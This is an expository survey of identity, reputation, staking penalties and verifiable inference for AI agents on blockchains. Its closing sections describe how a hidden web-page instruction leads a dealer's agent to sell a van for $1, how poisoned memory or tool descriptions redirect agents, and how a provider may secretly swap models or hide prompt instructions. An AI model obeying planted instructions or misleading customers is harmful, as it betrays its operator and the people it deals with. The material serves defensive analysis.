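ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and its contracts went live in January 2026. It defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores customers' feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

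Anyone can register an agent without permission or proof of identity. According to Ethereum's specification of the standard, Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputations of fake agents, and it leaves others to build systems that filter out untrustworthy reviewers. The owner of an agent's identity can also transfer it and the agent's record to someone else.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It counted about 173,000 registered agents, but only a small minority had a valid description and at least one live service.

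| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of owners' wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
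| Median cost of submitting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These percentages imply that roughly 12,000 agents have a live service. On Ethereum, nearly half of all identities came from 446 transactions that each registered several agents.

The registry forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. A single review with the highest score could lift the median rated agent above 90, which Xiong and colleagues used as a threshold for trust. More than 98% of reviews included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so readers could not tell whether the reviewer had been a customer.

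The flagged reviewers are suspected Sybils, not proven ones. Xiong and colleagues identified them largely by finding wallets first funded by the same source. One person may control such wallets, but a company that funds its customers' wallets could produce the same pattern.

The number of identities has continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, and over 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026 through x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. Registering on ERC-8004 costs almost nothing beyond the transaction fee. Registration is open and does not require a real name, but the feedback an agent receives is permanently public.

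#### Limiting losses without counting identities

Zhang and colleagues propose a design that limits how much Sybils can steal, without having to detect them. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain other agents. A customer can pay a provider only if a chain of trust connects them with enough unused capacity for the payment. The system reserves that capacity until the customer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

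Suppose honest agents have extended a total of 20 units of trust to agents that one attacker controls. The attacker can create thousands of identities and declare unlimited trust among them, but every payment from an honest customer still has to cross one of the links that make up those 20 units, so honest customers have at most 20 units at risk at any time. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit.

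An attacker could instead pose as a customer and leave bad feedback to use up the trust between honest agents. It must first pay honest providers and rate them well, because only this creates a route into the honest part of the network. If each chain of trust has at most H links, the attacker can destroy at most H − 1 units of trust between honest agents for every unit it has paid.

The design makes trust from honest agents scarce, rather than making names scarce. It requires founding agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and a new provider must pay one of them for its first link, which is another form of dues. It also publishes who trusts whom, which may reveal a company's suppliers and customers. An attacker can still earn more trust through good service and then betray its customers, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, but the design limits how much those customers can lose.

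#### Identifiers tied to an operator

Whitewashing becomes harder if every agent's identity can be traced to an operator, the person or organisation that runs it. Conventional platforms often work this way. They can require business credentials or a verified means of payment, keep records of past conduct, and suspend a customer's account. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a similar arrangement for agents that belong to different owners. In their design, a registrar binds each agent to a responsible human through a recorded chain of ownership, and penalties and rewards pass to that person.

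Creating a new key in such a system does not give an operator a new identity. The group can refuse all of the operator's agents, or take the operator to court if the harm is serious. However, someone has to verify every operator, and whoever does so can exclude people. Operators are not anonymous to the registrar, or to anyone else if the ownership record is public. Small developers and people in countries without widely accepted identity documents may find it hard to join. A determined culprit can still register through a shell company or a paid stand-in.

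Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures offer a compromise. An issuer could verify each operator and grant it one pseudonym per market, which all its agents would have to use. A proof of guilt against one agent would then exclude the operator from that market without revealing who it is. The pseudonym would have to belong to the operator rather than the agent, because an operator could get around a limit of one per agent by copying the agent. A court cannot fine an operator it cannot identify, so this arrangement supports exclusion and confiscation of deposits but not legal liability, unless someone keeps a way to reveal the operator's name.

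### Many identities, one model

Even a perfect registry of operators would not reveal a problem particular to software agents. Suppose 100 independent companies each run one agent in a group that tolerates 33 faults, and nobody has created a false identity. But 60 of the agents run the same AI model, and a certain kind of request causes that model to break the rules. If one such request reaches all 60, it can produce 60 faults at once.

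One defect shared by many agents has an effect similar to the one Douceur calculated for one attacker using many names. Counting identities therefore overstates the number of independent faults. When a single defect leads to proofs against 34 agents, those proofs may look like evidence of a conspiracy.

Removing the proven culprits may also achieve less than expected. The recovery procedures described earlier work because each exclusion reduces the share of faulty participants. If the group expels 34 agents that run the faulty model, the other 26 copies remain. No proof exists against these copies, but they may have followed the rules so far only because they haven't received a request that triggers the fault. If the replacements run the same model, the disposition that caused the fault returns under new names, although no operator intended to whitewash a bad record.

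Copies of a model can behave differently because their instructions, tools, memories and random choices differ. A fault in one copy is therefore a reason to test the others, not proof that they are guilty. Convicting a participant for what another copy did would violate soundness. A group could still suspend the other copies while it tests them, provided it treats the suspension as a precaution and does not take their deposits.

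A group can limit the danger by capping the share of votes held by agents that use the same model. Three models with equal shares are not enough, because the failure of one would make a full third of the group faulty. A group of 100 agents split evenly among four models would stay safe if every agent using one model failed. This applies Castro and Liskov's advice to use different software, but it may force some operators to choose a weaker model. Different models can also share weaknesses, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data or built them from the same base.

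Such a cap requires reliable information about which model each agent runs. A signature shows which key approved a message but not which model wrote it. An operator can claim to run a rare model to gain votes, or replace the model behind an established identity without changing the key. After a replacement, the agent keeps the reputation that the old model earned, so customers and other participants may be trusting a record that is little guide to the new model's behavior.

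## Deposits, slashing and whether the penalty arrives in time

A culprit can replace a discredited key in a fraction of a second, so proof-of-stake blockchains put participants' money at risk by requiring them to lock up deposits, called stakes, before they may vote. When someone presents a proof of guilt, the blockchain takes part or all of the culprit's deposit, a penalty known as slashing. For this to deter an attack, the culprit must expect to lose more than the attack earns, and the penalty must arrive before the culprit withdraws its deposit.

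### The deterrence condition

Let p be the probability that the group punishes an attacker, L the amount the attacker then loses, and G its gain, which it keeps either way. An attacker who cares only about money stays honest if

p × L > G

Suppose C and D could each gain $60,000 by spending the same coin twice, and each has deposited $100,000. The risk of losing the deposit deters them only if the chance of punishment is above 60%. If each had deposited only $50,000, they would profit from the attack even if punishment were certain.

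For C and D to be punished, the attack has to leave proof, the proof has to reach the others while the deposit is still locked, and the group has to carry out the penalty. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the probability of punishment, p, is about 73%. C and D then expect to lose $72,900 each, which is enough to deter them. If a long network outage reduces the chance of the proof arriving in time to 50%, p falls to about 41% and the expected loss to $40,500. The deposit would have to rise to about $148,000 to restore deterrence.

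An attacker's gain is harder to estimate than the deposit. The attacker may steal from several applications on the blockchain at once, or bet beforehand that the blockchain's currency will fall. Budish and colleagues mention that the attacker may also be a rival project or an unfriendly state. Such an attacker may value the damage more than any deposit it could lose.

### What slashing adds to the price of a bribe

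An outsider without any deposits could instead pay participants to attack. Some blockchains do not slash, on the theory that a successful attack would make their currency worthless and participants would not destroy their own savings. Kannan and Deb, who consider such payments in a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, argue that this theory fails even if the currency loses all its value.

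Suppose 900 participants have each deposited 100 coins, each earns 1 coin for honest work, and an attack needs a third of them. A briber promises each participant 2 coins for joining an attack that fails, and 0.01 coins' worth of another currency for joining one that succeeds. The table shows what a participant ends up with.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No slashing: refuses the bribe | 101 | 0 |
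| No slashing: accepts the bribe | **102** | **0.01** |
| Slashing: refuses the bribe | **101** | **100** |
| Slashing: accepts the bribe | 2 | 0.01 |

Without slashing, each participant does better by accepting the bribe, whatever the others do, because the collapse in price hurts those who refused as much as those who accepted. If everyone accepts, the attack succeeds and the briber pays only 300 × 0.01 = 3 coins.

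With slashing, only participants that accept the bribe lose their deposits, so the briber must offer at least 100 coins to each of 300 participants, or 30,000 coins in total. In general, slashing raises the cost of bribery from almost nothing to at least a third of all deposits.

Slashing matters even more when an attack would not affect the price of the deposited currency. EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, lets participants pledge their Ethereum deposits a second time to secure other services. An attack on one of those smaller services would probably not lower the price of Ethereum's currency, so the attackers would lose money only through slashing.

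Kannan and Deb develop the argument further with Raynor in *STAKESURE* (2024), which also uses confiscated deposits to compensate insured users. In both works, the bound of one-third assumes that participants who sign conflicting blocks lose their deposits. Whether they lose them depends on the network and on who controls the blockchain after the attack.

### Attacks that are expensive without a collapse

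Budish had argued in earlier work that gathering enough power for an attack can be surprisingly cheap, because the attacker needs to hold the resources only while the attack lasts. Suppose a blockchain pays its participants $100,000 an hour and competition has reduced their profits to zero, so they also spend about $100,000 an hour on electricity and capital. An attacker that needs up to twice their resources for six hours pays at most $1.2 million, even if the equipment or deposits are worth billions. Budish and colleagues conclude that the consequences an attacker faces afterwards are a more promising deterrent than the cost of gathering that power.

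They divide attacks into three kinds:

- A **cheap** attack leaves the attacker's resources worth as much as before.
- An attack that is **expensive due to collapse** costs the attacker something, but harms honest participants too. For example, Bitcoin's users could respond to an attack by changing the calculation that its mining machines perform, which would make honest miners' machines as useless as the attacker's.
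- An attack that is **expensive in the absence of collapse** costs the attacker part of its investment and costs honest participants nothing.

A protocol is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" (EAAC) if it meets two conditions, both of which assume that market prices stay fixed. Honest participants must always be able to recover everything they invested, and after any disagreement there must come a time when the attackers cannot recover all of theirs.

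Budish and colleagues proved three results about when this is possible:

| Conditions | Attacker's share of the resources | Can a protocol be EAAC? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive within a known time, but honest participants may be offline | One-half or more | No |
| Honest depositors are always online, but message delays have no known limit | One-third or more | No |
| Honest depositors are always online, and message delays have a known limit | Less than two-thirds | Yes |

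The first result extends the argument about offline participants to penalties. Any rule that took money from the guilty half would also take it from the honest half if the roles were reversed, because the records would be the same in both cases. Bitcoin and all other ordinary longest-chain protocols, including those that use deposits, therefore cannot guarantee that only the guilty are penalized.

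### How an outage lets the attackers withdraw first

In the second setting, proof of guilt may arrive too late. Suppose participants in the four-member group can recover their deposits 30 days after the ledger records a withdrawal request. A and B are correct, C and D are faulty, and the network connection between A and B has failed.

1. On day 0, C and D sign payment X with A and payment Y with B. They tell A that they have heard nothing from B, and tell B that they have heard nothing from A.
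2. On day 1, C and D ask both A and B to record their withdrawal requests. Each copy of the ledger has the three signatures it needs.
3. On day 31, the waiting period ends. Neither A nor B has seen a conflict, so both copies release the deposits, and C and D sell their coins.
4. On day 40, the connection returns. A and B compare certificates and prove that C and D are guilty, but no deposits remain to confiscate.

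A could not have prevented this by refusing to release the deposits. For all A knew, B had crashed, and C and D were honest participants who wanted to leave. A protocol that withheld C and D's deposits would also withhold those of honest participants in that situation. A longer waiting period would not help either, because under partial synchrony an outage can outlast any period the designer chooses.

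The same argument works with three equal groups of which only the middle one is faulty, so attackers need no more than a third of the deposits. They would not lose money from a fall in the currency's price either, since they have already sold. Budish and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result than the table states. Under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee that an attack costs the attacker anything, even if the protocol is allowed to harm honest participants as well.

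A designer can raise the one-third limit by accepting that the protocol will stop more easily. If the protocol only has to keep working when faulty participants hold up to 20% of the deposits, the impossibility proof applies to attackers who hold 60% or more.

### Keeping deposits locked until the evidence has spread

Budish and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that messages arrive within Δ*, the larger limit on delay that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's recovery procedure also uses. This limit might be a day or a week. Deposits must stay locked for longer than the evidence could take to spread.

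Their protocol, a version of Tendermint, divides time into epochs, each with a fixed set of voters. A participant that votes in one epoch cannot recover its deposit until at least the end of the next. If the group splits in epoch 5, every honest participant receives proof of guilt within 2Δ* of the first one entering epoch 6. With a Δ* of one week, an epoch must therefore last more than two weeks.

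This guarantee needs an extra round of voting because, in ordinary Tendermint, the evidence may not reach honest participants promptly, and the attackers could use the delay to leave. Once the evidence has spread, the honest participants use Dolev–Strong, an older signed-message protocol, to agree on a new starting state without the culprits' deposits.

Even when this works, an attacker may not lose all its deposits. It can break safety by using only a third of all deposits dishonestly, while its other participants follow the rules and so cannot be punished. An attacker with 40% of all deposits can keep a sixth of its own, and one with 60% can keep four-ninths. Both would lose a third of all deposits, so by the deterrence condition even certain punishment deters them only if the attack would earn less than that.

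#### Adding the delay to other protocols

Komatovic and colleagues describe how to obtain the same property from any consensus protocol with a fixed membership. Their method runs the original protocol afresh in each epoch and uses the deposits recorded at the end of one epoch to choose the voters for the next. To make sure that penalties arrive in time, they add the following rules:

1. Each epoch lasts more than twice the pessimistic limit on message delay.
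2. Signatures from holders of two-thirds of the deposits certify a log. A voter that receives a certified log forwards the signatures to everyone and signs a confirmation.
3. A participant accepts the log as final only after receiving confirmations from holders of two-thirds of the deposits.
4. If two final logs conflict, the participants use Dolev–Strong to agree on a new starting state that includes the penalties.

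The attackers hold less than two-thirds of the deposits, so they cannot confirm a log without at least one honest voter. That voter forwards the certificate when it confirms. If the group accepts two conflicting logs, honest voters have already sent out both certificates, and everyone receives this evidence before the next epoch ends.

*Bitcoin-IPC* (2025), a design for proof-of-stake networks whose deposits are held on Bitcoin, measures the timing of penalties and withdrawals in Bitcoin blocks. Let H be the reference height for an epoch and K a fixed number of blocks. After a conflict in that epoch, Bitcoin finalises the penalty by height H + K. A culprit who starts withdrawing without the others' cooperation cannot finish before height H + 2K, which is at least K blocks after the penalty is final.

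#### Releasing a deposit gradually

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) applies withdrawal delays to providers who run AI models for customers and might cheat just before leaving. After a withdrawal request, the amount the system can confiscate falls steadily to zero over a fixed number of rounds.

If a provider deposits $100,000 and gets it back evenly over 20 days, $75,000 is still at risk after five days and $25,000 after fifteen. After eight days, the remaining deposit no longer exceeds a $60,000 gain from cheating. A gradual release therefore has to last longer than one that keeps the whole deposit at risk until the final day.

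Any such delay also ties up the money of honest participants who want to leave. This adds to the cost that can make deposits self-defeating in Gatta and colleagues' model.

#### Forks from the distant past

An ordinary withdrawal delay does not protect against a long-range attack. In this attack, participants who once held more than two-thirds of the voting power withdraw their deposits, then use their old keys to sign a new branch that starts at a point when they still held that power. They have signed conflicting blocks, but, as Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi explain, slashing can take only deposits that are still locked.

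Komatovic and colleagues suggest that participants erase their old keys. This protects the chain's history if an attacker later takes over a participant who has left, but not if participants planned the attack and kept copies of their keys. Another remedy is to record checkpoints on Bitcoin, so that a branch created later lacks them. The same survey of Tendermint describes a design that uses these checkpoints to shorten withdrawals from weeks to a few hours.

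### Too late to slash

A blockchain carries out a penalty by including a transaction in a final block, and the participants who finalise blocks may be the ones facing the penalty. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) uses this weakness as the basis for a game-theoretic argument that does not require a network outage.

The usual argument for slashing is that it makes looking for accomplices dangerous. A participant that signs two conflicting blocks to see whether others follow can be convicted on those signatures before it knows whether it has support. Without slashing, it would lose nothing if no one followed. Chung and Liu-Zhang reply that participants can find out who is willing to collude before anyone signs a conflicting block.

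Their attack uses a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain itself:

1. Before a deadline, each willing participant signs a message of intent and registers with the contract. This message is not a vote, so it does not break the rule against signing conflicting blocks.
2. At the deadline, the contract adds up the members' voting power. If they have too little, the contract cancels the attack, and nobody has lost anything.
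3. If they have enough, the members finalise two conflicting blocks, for example to spend the same coins twice.
4. They refuse to finalise any block that contains a penalty against a member. They include their own withdrawal requests on both branches and keep control until they have recovered their deposits.

"Enough" means what Chung and Liu-Zhang call the monopoly threshold, the smallest share of voting power with which a coalition can always finalise any two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the ledger. Breaking safety alone takes a smaller share. In a group of 100 that decides by quorums of 67, a coalition of 67 has enough because it is a quorum by itself. A coalition of 50 can block penalties by withholding votes, but it needs honest votes to finalise anything.

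#### The equilibrium

Each participant in the model is either honest and always follows the protocol, or rational and maximises its own payoff. No participant knows how many of the others are rational. A successful attack earns each attacker ε, and an attacker loses its whole deposit if it is punished or fails to withdraw in time.

Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that the attack is an ex post Nash equilibrium, which means that however many rational participants there turn out to be, none can do better by departing from the plan if all the others follow it. Everyone's payoff is zero if there are too few rational participants. When there are enough, each one that follows the plan earns ε, while a participant that stays honest earns nothing.

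This holds for any positive ε. Suppose each deposit is $100,000 and the gain is $1. The deterrence condition then requires only that the chance of punishment, p, exceed one in 100,000. But members sign conflicting blocks only once they can block every penalty, so p is zero, and a larger deposit makes no difference.

Paying informers does not necessarily break up the coalition. Suppose the blockchain pays up to $100 for reporting each culprit in a group of 100. A contract among the members can require each of them to post $9,900 and destroy that money if anyone in the coalition is punished. A traitor could earn at most $9,900 by reporting the other 99, which would be no more than the money it lost.

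The blockchain could also make registration itself an offence, so Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a version in which members register through new accounts that nobody can link to them. A rule that convicted a participant of owning such an account might convict an honest one. This version assumes that everyone has equal voting power. It also requires each account to deposit at least twice the expected gain, so that members don't register several times.

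#### What the argument assumes

The model leaves out transaction fees, the cost of locking up money and, most importantly, any fall in the currency's value. If a successful attack reduced prices by 1%, each member would lose $1,000 on its deposit, far more than the $1 gain. But as in Kannan and Deb's bribery example, a participant that refuses to join still suffers this loss if the attack succeeds without it. If there are 70 rational participants and the attack needs 67, no single refusal can stop it, so each still does better by joining. If there are exactly 67, any one of them can prevent the fall by refusing. A likely fall in price therefore weakens the claim about tiny gains but doesn't always remove the incentive to join.

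Honest conduct is also an equilibrium, because a participant gains nothing by registering alone if everyone else follows the protocol. The result therefore shows that slashing does not rule out the attack, not that the attack would happen. It leaves open whether participants would expect enough others to join.

The attack is compatible with Budish and colleagues' positive result, which covers attackers with less than two-thirds of the deposits. In a protocol with two-thirds quorums, a coalition reaches this monopoly threshold, and the guarantee ends there. Chung and Liu-Zhang add a way for separate participants to form such a coalition without trusting one another or risking their deposits. They describe their construction as idealised and accept that slashing may still be useful against careless participants.

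### Penalties from outside the protocol

The coalition in *Too Late to Slash* escapes punishment because it controls the process that would impose it. It does not control a court, another blockchain that holds its deposits, or a community that abandons its version of the ledger.

In social slashing, operators and users agree to move to a new branch of the blockchain that removes the culprits' deposits. Kannan and Deb argue that a credible threat of social slashing can deter bribery even on a blockchain with no automatic penalties. Social slashing is easiest to justify after a double signature, because people who join later can check the signatures. If the accusation is censorship or silence, they have no such proof and cannot tell whether the community punished an attacker or expelled an innocent minority.

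Solana, a large blockchain, has relied on this approach. According to Helius, a Solana services company, honest participants would coordinate outside the system, restart the network and remove the offender's deposit. Solana has never slashed a participant, so nobody knows how quickly its community could agree on a culprit.

Withdrawal delays also help, because once the attackers have sold their coins, a new branch that cancels those coins takes money from the buyers instead. On a blockchain where withdrawals take weeks, the attackers have to keep blocking penalties for that whole time, while anyone who compares the two branches can see that the attackers finalised conflicting blocks.

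A court can take more than the deposit. If C gains $60,000 from an attack and has deposited only $50,000, slashing cannot deter it, but a judgment against its operator could recover other property. The court must again be able to identify the operator and have power over it.

A service built on another blockchain can leave enforcement to that blockchain. EigenLayer's participants have their deposits on Ethereum, so Ethereum can slash them for a provable fault even if a single participant controls the entire service. This does not protect against a coalition that dominates both the service and Ethereum.

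### Penalty rules and records

Ethereum punishes participants who break either of Casper FFG's two voting rules, propose two blocks for the same position, or cast two votes that name the same checkpoints but different latest blocks. *Part 2* of eth2book, a technical guide to Ethereum, describes three penalties.

The first penalty is immediate. An upgrade in 2022 set it at 1/32 of the deposit, or at most 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and another in May 2025 reduced it to 1/4,096 of the deposit.

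The second, the correlation penalty, comes 18 days later. It depends on how much other participants lost the right to vote for offences in the 18 days before and after. If a share s of all deposits belongs to participants slashed in that period, each loses a share 3s of its own deposit, up to the whole amount:

| Share of all deposits belonging to slashed participants | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|
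| 0.003% | About 0.01% of the deposit |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% |
| One-third or more | The whole deposit |

An operator therefore loses little for an isolated mistake, while a group large enough to break safety can lose its entire deposit. Because the rule treats simultaneous faults as a sign of an attack, it also penalizes operators severely when the same software error affects many of them at once.

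The third penalty is a series of small charges for missed votes. Ethereum locks the deposit for about 36 days after the offence is discovered and during that time charges the culprit as though it were absent. Participants who include evidence in a block receive a small reward.

On Cosmos chains, the consensus software supplies evidence of double-signing, and each chain chooses its own penalties and withdrawal period. Many chains also penalise absence. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* lists penalties from 0.01% to 100% of the deposit on that network, depending on the severity of the offence. People who back a participant with their own money share the loss.

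Ethereum has slashed very few participants. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases between the start of its proof-of-stake chain in December 2020 and 15 May 2023, of which 230 involved conflicting votes and 18 involved conflicting blocks. In 81% of cases, the chain recorded the penalty within ten slots (about two minutes) of the offence. AMBCrypto, a trade news site, reported that by September 2025 the total was below 500 out of 1.2 million participants, or about 0.04%.

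Almost all of these cases seem to have been mistakes. According to eth2book, all but one appear to have come from operators running the same keys on two machines, a mistake that also causes double votes on Tendermint chains. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks from their builders to proposers.

In the largest recent incident, on 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed about 40 participants for conflicting votes. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) attributes the incident to operator error rather than a software fault. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that most of the operators had links to Ankr, a company that runs participants for others. One participant lost about 0.3 ETH, then worth roughly $1,300.

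These records show that Ethereum can detect and punish double-signing quickly when the network works and most participants are honest. They contain no case in which a coalition large enough to split the ledger tried to withdraw its deposits before being punished or to block the punishment. The small number of attacks may mean that slashing deters them, or only that few participants have wanted to attack.

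## What can be proved about the conduct of an AI agent

Ethereum can usually punish a double vote within minutes, because two conflicting signed votes are enough to prove it. AI agents can misbehave in many more ways, and only some leave evidence this conclusive.

Suppose a car dealer's AI agent negotiates with customers and signs its messages. If it signs one contract selling a van to Alice and another selling the same van to Bob, the two contracts prove a fault, as C's signatures on X and Y did. Signed documents can also prove that the agent broke a rule, if a program can check that rule. For example, if the dealer has published a signed rule limiting discounts to 10% and the agent signs a sale at 25% below the signed list price, anyone can confirm the violation by running a program that compares the three documents.

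Suppose the agent tells Alice that the van has never been in an accident, when it has. The signature proves that the message was signed with the agent's key. But an honest agent with an incomplete repair record would have written the same thing, so the message is not a proof of guilt. A mechanic could establish that the van was damaged, and the agent's files might show that it had received a report of the accident. This evidence could persuade a court, but somebody has to judge what the message meant and what information the agent had. If another AI model judges this, it may also be wrong.

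Designers can make some harmful content checkable. The dealer could require the agent to attach the official repair record to every contract, and a program would then detect any missing record. No list of such rules can cover every misleading thing an agent might write. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds that agents can cause harm by combining actions they are permitted to take. An agent allowed to read customer files and email suppliers could email a customer's file to a supplier, and a program that checks each permission separately would find nothing wrong.

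### Why replaying a language model is unreliable

PeerReview's replay check works only for deterministic software. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system then picks one partly at random. The computer derives its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can easily reproduce them.

The scores are harder to reproduce. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the text that follows may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model that always chose the highest-scoring token produced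 80 different outputs when given the same prompt 1,000 times.

Software that fixes the order of operations can remove much of this variation on a single type of hardware, which makes an exact replay possible. But whoever checks the agent needs the same hardware and software, and access to the model. The log must also contain everything the agent received, including web pages and tool results, because these may have changed since.

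### Checking outputs statistically

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small numerical differences. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed in advance. The verifier later runs the model on the provider's text and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. If the provider's token differs, the verifier measures how close that token came to being chosen.

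Suppose that, after adding the random numbers, the verifier's scores are 5.2 for "no", 5.1 for "yes" and 2.4 for "maybe", so it expects "no". If the provider's text has "yes", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "maybe", the gap is 2.8, which suggests a different model, seed or setting. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest machines.

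More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect departures from the promised set-up while falsely flagging at most 1% of honest batches. For two models with about 8 billion parameters, it needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect that a provider had compressed the model to 4-bit numbers, which saves money but can lower quality. Detecting subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With a larger model and honest providers on different types of hardware, the basic version of the method could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness, though it could when the verifier's hardware matched the provider's.

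A slightly altered model often chooses the same tokens as the original, so a short reply may contain no trace of the change. The method is therefore better at detecting a provider that regularly alters its model than at proving anything about a single message. A group that tests 100 honest agents every day with a 1% false-positive rate will also wrongly flag one a day on average. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which agents to investigate, but not for penalizing them by taking a deposit.

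Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which the provider records while generating the text. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier method, reported no false positives or false negatives in its own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold misses small changes such as compression.

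A more basic weakness of fingerprints is that they show only that the model could have processed a text, not that it generated the text. A dishonest provider can write any reply, run the correct model over it and submit genuine fingerprints. Token-DiFR prevents this because the seed leaves the provider very little choice of words.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a user who receives a reply cannot check whether it came from the advertised model or from a cheaper substitute that a routing service chose. A cryptographic proof lets the user check this without rerunning the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters. It then sends a proof with each reply that the committed model produced the text.

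*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids the rounding problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions does not affect the result. The customer sends a random number with the prompt, and the seed depends on both, so the provider cannot choose it alone. The proof covers every token, including the random choices and where the reply stops. A false claim has roughly a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing on each attempt.

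On one graphics processor, proving a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. Proofs for the three models that Solberg tested are between 106 and 477 mebibytes and take 19 to 56 seconds to check. The proofs leak information about the parameters. A customer could reconstruct the whole model after about 19,000 proofs, so the system suits only models that are already public.

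Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the parameters and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only one token, the highest-scoring continuation of the preceding text, and the system does not check random sampling. It would also accept a reply that the provider cut short.

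Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. With Sable, that version's highest-ranked token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard test, although the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves replies from ordinary serving software by checking that each operation's rounding stays within permitted limits. In calibration on five models, none of about 3.8 million checks rejected honest work. Those tests measure false accusations, and Song relies on a computer-checked proof to address the risk that a false claim passes.

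The version of the model that an agent runs matters because safety tests apply to a particular model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proof of the model version as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such a proof would let an auditor tell whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested or a modified version.

None of these proofs shows that the model's answer was true or its conduct acceptable. In the van example, a proof could show that the agreed model wrote the false assurance while the accident report was in its prompt. This would rule out a secret switch to another model and the excuse that the report never arrived. Someone would still have to decide whether the model misled Alice deliberately or misread the report.

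A provider can also influence the result without falsifying a proof, for example by adding instructions to the prompt and hiding them from the customer. Sable requires the customer to receive the full prompt, but Song's design keeps hidden instructions secret. With random sampling, a provider could also keep refusing to answer until a new random number from the customer produces the reply it wants. Each refusal is an omission, so the reason for it is hard to prove.

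### What a signature identifies

A signature identifies a key, and everything else about the sender needs separate evidence.

| Question about a signed message | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which key approved it? | The signature |
| Which model wrote it? | A cryptographic proof, or statistical checks over many messages |
| What instructions had the model received? | A proof that covers the full prompt, if the investigator may read it |
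| Who wrote those instructions? | Signatures on each part of the prompt, if the writers added them |
| Who is responsible for the agent? | A registry that ties the key to an operator |
| Did a thief use the key? | Nothing in the message, because a thief's signature looks the same |

The hardest thing to prove is who wrote the instructions that the agent followed. Suppose the dealer's agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to sell the next van for $1, and obeys it. The key is genuine, the model is the advertised one, and the dealer approved neither the instruction nor the sale. The signed contract proves that the agent broke the discount rule, but nothing in the evidence identifies the person who planted the instruction.

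The cause may also lie in an earlier session. The agent security survey describes an agent that retrieves a document in a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. An investigator who replayed only the later session would find a model responding normally to its inputs. An attacker can also hide malicious instructions in a tool's description.

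A proof of guilt is still useful here because it shows which agent the group should stop trusting until somebody finds the cause. The dealer may also learn from it that there has been an intruder. It is a weaker basis for punishing the dealer, who is also a victim of the attack.

### Experiments on agreement among language models

*Can AI Agents Agree?*, published in March 2026, tested whether language-model agents could reach consensus. Each agent began with a whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents sent each other a proposed number with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and one of them had started with it. They had no reason to prefer any particular number.

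The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first ran 600 games in which every agent was honest:

| Honest agents only | Games that ended in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that malicious agents might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, given no such warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
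| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

An ordinary program would solve this version in one round, for example by having every participant adopt the smallest number proposed. The warning made agreement less likely even though it was false, which suggests that telling agents to be on guard can itself hinder agreement.

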